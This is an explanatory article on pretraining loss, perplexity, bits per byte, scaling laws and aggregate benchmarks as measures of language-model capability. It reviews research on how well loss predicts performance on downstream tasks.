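# Pretraining Loss and Aggregate Benchmarks as Measures of AI Capability

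## What are pretraining loss and aggregate benchmarks?

Pretraining loss and aggregate benchmark scores are two measures of how capable a language model is. Pretraining loss is the average error a model makes when it predicts unfamiliar text, one small piece at a time. An aggregate benchmark score combines a model's results on many tests, such as exam questions, arithmetic problems and programming exercises. Researchers use both to compare models and to plan larger ones. They can get the loss from training with almost no extra work, but it isn't directly connected to any particular task. A benchmark score does measure performance on specific tasks, but it depends on which tasks people choose to include.

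### Tokens, training and held-out text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Common English words are mostly one token each, while words in other languages tend to be split into smaller parts. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), shows a twelve-word German title that comes to 27 tokens. In another of the book's examples, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats.

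Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text, mostly web pages. They keep adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that really came next. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on over 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. This is often not what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early case in which a model answered the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" with "The small dog crossed the road."

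Post-training turns a base model into one that follows instructions. Developers fine-tune the model on example instructions paired with suitable responses, then train it to give the kinds of responses people prefer, and then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Pretraining loss is measured on the base model, whereas the benchmark scores that companies advertise usually come from the post-trained model.

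Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which developers keep out of the training data. If test passages end up in the training data, the model assigns them artificially high probabilities and the loss comes out too low. This problem, called data contamination, also inflates benchmark scores, since many benchmark questions are on the public web. A held-out set can include many kinds of text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports results on a set of 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, computer code and Wikipedia articles.

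### Loss and perplexity

Take a held-out text of T tokens, and let p₁ be the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second token after reading the first, and so on. The loss is

L = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

In technical usage, "surprise" means −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. How the model spread the remaining probability over other tokens makes no difference. Surprise is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

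Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses on these tokens are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the mean loss is 2 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the mean loss in bits, which here is 2² = 4. (In nats the mean loss is 1.386, and e to the power 1.386 is again 4.) The model did as well on average as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

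Perplexity depends on the text as much as on the model, as an example from Jurafsky and Martin shows. A model that gives red, green and blue a probability of 1/3 each has a perplexity of 3 on any sequence of those colours. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the sequence red, red, red, red, blue, but 10 on a sequence of only blue. The textbook also reports perplexities for very simple models built from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. A model that used only word frequencies had a perplexity of 962 on new articles. A model that also used the previous word had a perplexity of 170, and one that used the previous two words had a perplexity of 109.

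### Bits per byte

Per-token loss and perplexity are misleading when two models split text differently. Suppose the three tokens above spell out 12 bytes of text (a byte stores one plain English letter). Another model splits the same 12 bytes into six tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both models have a total loss of 6 bits, so both gave the whole passage a probability of 1/64. Yet the second model looks far better, with a loss of 1 bit per token and a perplexity of 2, compared with 2 bits and 4 for the first.

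Dividing by bytes removes this illusion:

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × (loss in nats / ln 2)

Both models now score 0.5. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) gives the usual argument for the measure, which is that the byte count depends only on the raw text and so is the same for every tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large public collection of training text, provides some realistic values. A model trained on that collection scored about 1.00 bits per byte on held-out web pages and 1.07 on books, while a model trained on a different set of web text scored 1.09 and 1.23.

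Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) examines untrained models that give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. If the vocabulary is just the 256 possible bytes, such a model has a loss of 8 bits per byte. With a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens, its loss is about 14.6 bits per token, or only 3.6 bits per byte if a token covers four bytes on average. The score has more than halved without any learning. On English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000; for Hindi the best size was 504 and for Russian 117,000. Bits per byte therefore measures the tokenizer and the model together, so comparisons of loss are safest between models that share a tokenizer.

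### The basic scaling law

Much of the interest in loss comes from how predictably it falls with scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They estimated that doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5% when data was plentiful. They advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4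 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and outperformed it on a wide range of tasks.

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is still the most widely used:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from limited model size, and it shrinks as the model grows. The term B/D^b is the corresponding extra loss from limited training data. The constants A, B, E, a and b come from fitting the curve to the losses of real training runs, so they apply only to the kind of text and the tokenizer used in those runs.

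The published constants were slightly wrong because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read 240 data points off a figure in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They found E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, where the original had E = 1.69. The main conclusion still holds, and the corrected formula is more consistent with it. The new constants recommend about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70. A ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, because a small model with a lot of training is cheaper to run.

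Putting Chinchilla's size and training data into the corrected formula gives 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97 nats per token. Doubling both the parameters and the data takes four times the compute and lowers the loss to about 1.94, a drop of less than 2%. The floor E makes up over nine tenths of the loss, so differences between large models look tiny even when the models differ greatly in compute. The formula doesn't show how such a difference in loss affects ability.

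### Benchmarks, chance level and combined scores

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together represent some ability of interest. In GSM8K, for instance, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is that the final answer must match the reference answer exactly. Accuracy is the share of correct answers.

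Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level, the score that guessing would earn. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with four options each, so a random guesser gets about 25%. A score of 30% on MMLU is therefore only slightly better than guessing, while 30% on problems that require a written-out number is a real achievement. The scoring method can also shift the chance level. When Schaeffer and Koyejo scored untrained models on MMLU by the letter of the answer, accuracy was 22.95% for every vocabulary size, because the scoring program resolves ties in favour of the first option, which is correct 22.95% of the time.

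One common correction is to rescale each score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect result stays at 1:

rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chinchilla's accuracy of 67.5% on MMLU becomes about 57% on this scale.

An aggregate benchmark goes a step further and merges many results. MMLU is already an average over subjects, and collections such as BIG-bench average over more than 200 quite different tasks. The simplest method is a plain mean, but the outcome can depend on details that look like bookkeeping. Here are two invented models on two invented tests:

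| | Yes/no test (chance 50%) | Written-answer test (chance near 0%) | Plain average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 75% | 43% | 59% | 46.5% |

Model A has the higher plain average, but rescaling the scores puts Model B ahead, even though neither model's answers have changed. The single number also doesn't show that the models have different strengths.

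### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists faced the question of whether to trust test scores long before computer scientists did, and the terms used to discuss it come from psychology. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Predictive validity is how well its score predicts performance outside the test.

A written driving exam has poor construct validity as a test of driving ability if people can pass it by memorising road signs without knowing how to judge a gap in traffic. If people with higher marks go on to have fewer accidents, the exam has predictive validity, whatever the reason. It could have predictive validity without construct validity if careful people both study harder and drive more carefully. Marks would then predict accidents quite well without measuring driving skill, but the prediction would break down once driving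 schools started to drill everyone for the exam.

Benchmark makers often leave both questions unanswered. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Bean and colleagues also show how a test can miss its target unnoticed, using the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that now serves as an AI benchmark. AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore does not predict how a model will handle large numbers.

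Pretraining loss is almost by definition a valid measure of text prediction, but it is open to doubt as a measure of reasoning, knowledge or danger.

### Comparing, forecasting and triggering

People put capability measures to at least three uses, and the validity they need differs.

A measure used to compare two existing models has to rank them correctly. A bias that affects both equally doesn't change the ranking. Construct validity matters most, meaning that the model with the higher score should have more of the ability being tested, not just be better at handling the answer format.

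Forecasting requires predictive validity across a gap in scale, because the aim is to infer what a large model will do from results on small ones. A measure can be good for comparing models but bad for forecasting. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on the finding that models with the same loss, trained on the same data, have the same capabilities, even ones nobody could have named in advance. Loss is therefore a good way to compare such models. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance was noisy, stayed flat, reversed direction or jumped.

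The remaining use is to trigger a safety duty, such as a legal obligation to test a model for dangerous abilities once a number passes a set threshold. Several laws use training compute this way. A trigger must be accurate near the threshold and for the particular danger the duty addresses, even when the developer wants to stay below the threshold. It does not need to distinguish finely between models or forecast far ahead. Letting a dangerous model through unexamined is worse than a false alarm, which wastes some testing. A broad average could rank models correctly for years and still fail as a trigger if one harmful skill rose sharply while the other skills in the average barely changed.

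## What does next-token prediction loss capture, and what does it miss?

The case for using loss to measure ability starts from the fact that loss has two parts. The first comes from the unpredictability of the text itself and would remain for any predictor. The second measures how far the model falls short of the best possible prediction.

### The entropy of the text and the model's share

Let P be the true distribution of the next token, given everything that came before it, and let Q be the distribution the model computes. The expected loss is the cross-entropy of the two, which splits into two terms:

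H(P, Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The first term, H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x), is the entropy of the text, which is the average surprise of a predictor that knew the true probabilities. The second term, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)], is the divergence of the model from the text. It is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P. Adding the two sums cancels the log P(x) terms and leaves −Σ P(x) log Q(x), the expected loss.

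Suppose a sentence continues with "tea" or "coffee" equally often, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its average loss is 1.32 bits, of which 1 bit is entropy and 0.32 bits is divergence. Training can remove only the divergence. But if an earlier page mentions that the speaker hates coffee, the entropy is almost zero for a model whose input includes that page. The lowest achievable loss therefore depends on how much of the text the model is given.

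Nobody can observe P, so the floor, the constant E in the scaling formula, must be estimated. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected E by nearly four times the reduction in loss that the refitted formula predicts from quadrupling Chinchilla's compute. This uncertainty hardly matters when comparing two models on the same text with the same tokens, because the entropy cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. The model with the lower loss is closer to the true distribution.

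Claude Shannon made the first good estimate of the floor for English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had a subject guess passages from a biography letter by letter, continuing at each letter until the guess was right. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was correct 80 times out of 100. From the number of guesses needed, Shannon calculated that the entropy lay between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. With no preceding letters, the upper bound was 4.03 bits.

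### Prediction as compression

Shannon saw that good guessing also shortens a text. In one passage of 129 letters, his subject guessed 89 correctly. Those 89 could be replaced with dashes without losing information, because an identical twin of the subject would make the same guesses and could restore the original. Two copies of a language model can shorten and restore a text in the same way.

Arithmetic coding turns this into a practical method. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one slice for each possible token, with each slice as wide as the probability the model gives that token. It keeps the slice for the token that comes next in the text, then divides that slice in the same way for the following token, until the text ends. The width of the final interval is the probability the model gives the whole text, and specifying a number inside an interval of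 width w takes about −log₂ w bits. The three-token text from the earlier explanation of loss leaves an interval 1/64 wide, which takes about 6 bits, the same as its total loss. The decoder runs the same model to recover the tokens from the number. Apart from a small overhead, total loss in bits is the length of the compressed file, so training a model to lower its loss is training it to compress text.

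Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tried this with real models in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Chinchilla compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the compression program gzip. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so memory may account for some of that. But Chinchilla, which learned mostly from text, also compressed fragments of photographs to 48.0% of their size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%.) A model that had only memorised common phrases could not do this, so Chinchilla must have picked up the regularities of each image or recording from the few bytes it had just read.

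The idea that compression might measure intelligence is older than these models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it through a 1999 proposal to use text compression as an intelligence test and the Hutter Prize of 2006, which rewards the compression of Wikipedia. The idea is appealing because a short description of varied data has to exploit the data's real structure. But decompressing the data requires the model as well as the compressed file. When Delétang and colleagues counted Chinchilla's parameters, the total for one gigabyte of data came to about 140 times the data's original size. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also notes that a strict count should include the parameters. Ordinary loss leaves them out, so a model can lower its loss by storing facts as well as by finding structure, without any penalty for the storage.

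### What a single token can demand

Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word, but others require knowledge or reasoning. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", where confidently predicting "Tupelo" depends on knowing the fact. After "37 × 48 =", confidently predicting "1776" depends on multiplying, unless the model has memorised the product. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge or reasoning has a higher divergence on such tokens.

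A model with no divergence on any human text would have to match every ability that leaves a trace in writing, and infer things the writer knew, such as the result of an experiment that the next line reports. *quick thoughts on language models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the task as modelling the thoughts behind the text, and concludes that perfect performance would be far superhuman. It adds that current methods may never come close to perfect performance. The loss of real models is still some way above its minimum. It indicates roughly how much divergence remains, but not which abilities are missing.

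Low loss also doesn't guarantee that a model can act well. When researchers measure loss, the model is given the correct text before each token, even if it predicted earlier tokens badly. But a model generating text has to continue from its own output, so small errors can build up. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) warns that a model can predict better than people and still plan poorly.

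### A skill that disappears in the average

Suppose one token in 1,000 requires some particular skill, and a model learns it. The probability it gives to the correct token in those places rises from 0.01 to 0.9, and nothing else changes. The fall in mean loss is

0.001 × ln(0.9 / 0.01) = 0.001 × 4.50 ≈ 0.0045 nats

The model has gone from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, but its loss, which is near 2, has fallen by about 0.2%. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, about 18% more compute, spread evenly over parameters and data, would lower the loss of a model of Chinchilla's size by the same amount. Making half of all tokens 0.9% more probable would also lower it that much, and no user would notice the change.

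A large enough held-out set can make a difference of 0.0045 nats detectable, but the total is the same whether the gain came from one new skill or from slightly better comma prediction. Researchers can distinguish the two by measuring loss on the relevant tokens separately, if they know which tokens those are.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that a low average loss can hide a wrong answer. They studied models that copy a string of zeros and ones. For a wide class of Transformers (the design behind most language models), if a model can copy some string of unlimited length with complete confidence, it must copy other strings wrongly even though its average loss on them approaches zero as they get longer. For example, if a model copying 999 zeros followed by a one is certain of every zero but gives the final one a probability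 of 0.01, it gets the copy wrong with an average loss of only 0.0046 nats. Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small model trained only to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

Their other objection is that loss mixes accuracy with confidence, even on a single prediction. Suppose two models answer yes/no questions. One is right 70% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.7, so its average loss is 0.61 nats. The other is right 75% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.95, so its average loss is 0.79 nats. Choosing the model with the lower loss would select the less accurate one. This is reasonable if the probabilities themselves matter, as in weather forecasting, but a mistake if only the answers matter.

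### People are worse at the task than small models

A natural way to interpret loss is to measure a typical person's loss and see which models beat it. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tried this with two online games. In the first, 60 people read random web text and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after every guess. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, over roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

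Accuracy isn't the same as loss, however. Measuring loss directly would require people to write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, which nobody can do. In the second game, 54 people therefore saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by GPT-2. They rated the probability that a given token was the real one, choosing from eleven options between 1% and 99%. From 1,640 comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that humans have higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters.

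The second result is weaker. Some players found the scoring confusing, and people who are bad at stating probabilities would get a high perplexity even if they were good at predicting text. The first game avoids this problem, but players had to predict tokens, which are unfamiliar units. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. Still, both games suggest that models predict text better than people, and Oh and Linzen conclude that current models predict words far better than readers do. They attribute this to the models' memory. A child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion, and a model can recall the exact wording of a passage thousands of words back.

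A model with lower loss than a person is better at next-token prediction, but its loss alone doesn't show whether it is better at anything else. GPT-2 had lower loss than people even though, as Shlegeris and colleagues point out, people wrote much more coherent text. A writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to assign accurate probabilities to all the plausible ones, including names and turns of phrase that don't affect coherence.

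### Long documents

Understanding long texts is a real example of a diluted skill. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Developers have often cited low perplexity on long texts as evidence that their models can use a long window. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that LLaMA2, which has a window of only 4,096 tokens and cannot handle long texts, had perplexity comparable to that of models built for long texts.

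*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang et al., 2024) traces the problem with perplexity to averaging across tokens. In one of its test tasks, a model has to find a number in a long list and report it in a set sentence whose other words are all predictable from the question. Perplexity on the number tracked the model's accuracy closely, while perplexity on the other tokens had almost no relation to it.

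Ordinary documents don't come with the important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues devised a way to find them. A strong model predicts each token twice, once with the full document and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. The method keeps a token if the full document makes it at least e² (about 7.4) times as probable, and if the model then gives it a probability above about 0.14. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict whatever the context. In a set of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens depended this strongly on distant text. LongPPL is the perplexity of a model on the selected tokens alone. Fang and colleagues compared it with scores on three long-context benchmarks, where a good measure should have a correlation close to −1, since lower perplexity ought to go with higher scores:

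| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Loss on the selected tokens also seems to keep the regularity that makes overall loss attractive. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured LongPPL in 109 training configurations across five model sizes. A formula fitted to the smaller models predicted the logarithm of LongPPL for the larger ones with an average error below 2%.

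So the problem is less with log probability than with giving every token equal weight. LongPPL corrects this for only one skill, though, which is using distant text. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out short chains of reasoning and found a rank correlation of 0.82 for ordinary perplexity and about 0.6 for two versions of LongPPL. LongPPL works because a program can detect dependence on distant text by removing that text. No equally simple test exists for tokens that require, say, an understanding of virology, so someone would have to choose the passages by hand.

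### Why published losses cannot be ranked

The entropy cancels only when both models predict the same text. On different texts, the difference between two losses includes the difference between two unknown entropies, which can easily be larger than the difference between the models. Shannon found that people were somewhat worse at predicting newspapers, scientific writing and poetry than ordinary literary English. A developer whose held-out set contains a lot of repetitive computer code will report a lower loss than one who tests the same model on poetry.

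Bits per byte corrects only for differences in token size. Suppose one developer reports a loss of 1.9 nats per token on web pages, at 4.5 bytes per token, and another reports 1.7 nats per token on a mixture with more code, at 3.5 bytes per token. The second model has the lower loss per token, but the first has the lower loss in bits per byte, at 0.61 against 0.70. Neither ranking shows which model is better, because the losses were measured on different text.

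Comparing results on different texts can also distort estimates of how close models are to the floor. Chinchilla's 8.3% on Wikipedia is 0.66 bits per byte, near the bottom of Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. But Shannon used a biography reduced to 26 letters and the space, while the Wikipedia file contains capitals, punctuation and much repetitive formatting code. A 2020 presentation with a similar flaw put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues found that the two figures came from different collections of text, and that the human figure was extrapolated from people's ratings of how natural sentences sounded.

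Loss on the same text also depends on how much context the model sees. In experiments by Delétang and colleagues, gzip compressed the Wikipedia file to 32.3% of its original size when it processed the file whole, but only to 48.1% when it processed separate 2,048-byte pieces. A language model tested on short excerpts has a similar handicap. The tokenizer's effect on bits per byte, described earlier for untrained models, also changes with the size of a trained model. Delétang and colleagues trained small models on the same text with different tokenizers. With 200,000 parameters, a model compressed better using a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens than using single characters (19.3% against 22.9%). With 38 million parameters, single characters worked better (6.4% against 9.0%).

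For these reasons, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) claims that equal loss means equal performance only for models that share a training corpus, a tokenizer and an architecture. Those conditions often hold within one developer's series of models, where loss is a useful guide to performance, but they usually don't hold between developers. A fair comparison between developers would require running every base model on the same new documents, with the same amount of context, and reporting bits per byte. It would also require the models' token probabilities from before post-training, which changes them. Even then, the ranking would hold only for the kind of text in the test.

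## Does lower loss mean better performance on tasks?

Among base models trained on the same data, lower loss usually means better performance when scores are averaged over many tasks. On a single task the relation is much less reliable, and changing the training data can reverse it.

### Many developers' models on the same text

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, compares 31 public base models with between 1.3 and 72 billion parameters, from developers including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The researchers measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode text, using the same text and the same amount of context for every model to make the comparison fair. For English, bits per character is nearly the same as bits per byte. The text came from web pages, Python code and mathematics papers from June to October 2023, so that few of the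 models would have been trained on it. The researchers then tested the models on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, programming and mathematics.

Models that compressed the text better also scored higher. The correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that all the models lay exactly on a downward-sloping line. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. The fitted line's predictions of the models' average scores were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, which is accurate enough to distinguish a weak model from a strong one but not to rank two models with similar scores.

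The correlation depends on how closely the text matches the task. It became much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. Even a modest mismatch weakened it slightly. For MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, the correlation was −0.93 with compression of textbooks and −0.89 with compression of web pages.

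They also left three of Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics result. These models scored above the line, and they gave unusually high probabilities to the text of benchmark questions, which suggested that the questions had been in their training data. The −0.95 for mathematics therefore applies only to models without obvious contamination. Loss on fresh text could also help detect contamination, since a model that scores far above the line may have trained on the test.

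### Averages and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) studied the relation under more controlled conditions in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three large collections of mostly web text called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They measured each model's loss on held-out text from C4 and its error rate on a set of tasks. Among models with the same training data, the average error over 17 tasks followed a simple curve:

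average error = ε − k × exp(−γL)

L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the results. The exponential term grows as the loss falls, so the error falls too. Each further reduction of the same size in the loss lowers the error by more than the last.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the curve to smaller models and used it to predict the error rates of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The table shows how far off each prediction was, as a percentage of the true error rate. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible ending to a short passage. In LAMBADA, it predicts a passage's last word. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions.

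| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 79.58% | 15.01% | 28.96% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 25.73% | 14.39% | 5.21% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 81.96% | 16.55% | 26.06% |

The average follows loss more closely than individual tasks do, largely because the tasks' deviations tend to cancel out. If each of 17 tasks strays from its own trend by about 4 points, independently of the others, their average strays by only 4/√17, or about 1 point. The best figure was probably also partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left a single model, with 1.4 billion parameters, out of the fit, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

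Task scores are also unstable within a single training run. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) tested seven models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, at many checkpoints (copies saved during training). Scores rose over the whole run, but in every category except machine translation they kept fluctuating between checkpoints. Answers to many individual questions switched between right and wrong until late in training. Over the last fifth of the largest model's checkpoints, its multiple-choice score averaged 50.7% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, while its average over all categories had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Larger models were not reliably steadier. Averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints reduced the fluctuations.

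This noise can hide the effect of a small difference in loss. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two models with 130 million parameters whose losses differed by 0.017. One did better on four of seven tasks and the other on three, and their mean accuracies were 41.7% and 42.0%. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used models of similar size and discarded five of its ten benchmarks because they gave no useful signal. On the other five, lower loss went with higher average accuracy, but individual benchmarks were too noisy to rank the training methods. For models this small, loss is often a better guide to the best method than benchmarks are, because many tasks are too hard for them.

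### Why the training data matter

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) set out in *LLMs on the Line* to find which choices affect the relation between loss and task performance. They changed one ingredient of training at a time, retrained the model from scratch, and checked whether the new model followed the same curve as the old one. In all they used more than 6,000 checkpoints, including some from other groups' public models. Their measure of task performance was the model's loss on the correct answer, given the question. This task loss followed the formula

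task loss = K × (L − E₁)^κ + E₂

where L is the loss on ordinary held-out text, E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on the text and on the task, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the training data moved the curve a lot, changing the tokenizer or architecture moved it slightly, and changing the parameter count, context length or usual optimiser settings barely moved it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from pairs of models with about 420 million parameters. Each pair had a Llama, which is a Transformer, and a Mamba, which instead reads text by updating a running summary. In the table, text loss is averaged over five text collections and task loss over five benchmarks.

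| Training data | Model | Text loss | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

Within each pair, the two designs have similar task losses. But the Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 differ by 0.87 in task loss, despite having nearly the same text loss. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest text loss but do worse on the tasks than the models trained on educational pages, so choosing training data by text loss alone would have led to the wrong choice here.

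This seems to conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose models had very different training data but still lay close to one line. They probably got this result for two reasons. They matched the text to the tasks, so a model trained on little mathematics would have both a high loss on mathematics papers and a low score on mathematics problems. Their models also varied so much in overall ability that shifts due to training data look small by comparison.

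Mayilvahanan and colleagues' result is limited to task loss, which can fall without accuracy rising, because a model can give the correct answer more probability and still prefer a wrong one. One of their Mamba models never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, although its task loss followed the curve.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) also tested accuracy in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on documents from a single collection. Some models were trained on each document once, others on the documents repeatedly, and a third group also on paraphrases, in which another language model had rewritten the documents as questions, tables and other formats. All the runs fell on one curve when mean accuracy on five benchmarks was plotted against bits per byte on held-out text.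 The bits per byte of correct answers on harder benchmarks such as GSM8K also fell on one curve. Since paraphrases didn't move the curve, "the same data" can apparently include different versions of the same documents. It is still unknown whether this holds for much larger models or other collections.

Which training data gives better task performance at a given loss can also depend on the held-out text used to measure that loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie and colleagues re-examined Gadre and colleagues' models using two held-out texts, one of web text from C4 and one of code in 100 programming languages. They compared scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. Among models with the same loss on the web text, those trained on RedPajama did better than those trained on C4, but among models with the same loss on code, those trained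 on C4 did better.

Both comparisons used the same models and the same answers, and differed only in which models had equal loss. RedPajama includes a lot of code, so even a fairly weak model trained on it can predict code well. C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it must be stronger overall to reach the same loss. Matching the two on code therefore pairs a weaker RedPajama model with a stronger C4 model, and the stronger model does better on a test about conversation. So a claim that one dataset gives better performance "at equal loss" means little unless we know which text the loss was measured on.

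### Six kinds of curve

Lourie and colleagues also sorted Gadre and colleagues' 46 tasks by the shape of the curve relating performance to loss. Eighteen tasks were predictable, which is the 39% cited earlier, and the other 28 fell into five irregular groups. The table illustrates all six groups with invented scores for five models, ordered from highest loss to lowest.

| Kind of curve | Loss 3.6 | Loss 3.3 | Loss 3.0 | Loss 2.7 | Loss 2.4 |
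|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 30% | 35% | 41% | 48% | 56% |
| Noisy | 30% | 42% | 34% | 53% | 47% |
| Nonmonotonic | 30% | 38% | 44% | 39% | 33% |
| Inverse | 50% | 46% | 41% | 37% | 32% |
| Trendless | 26% | 24% | 27% | 25% | 26% |
| Breakthrough | 25% | 26% | 27% | 50% | 68% |

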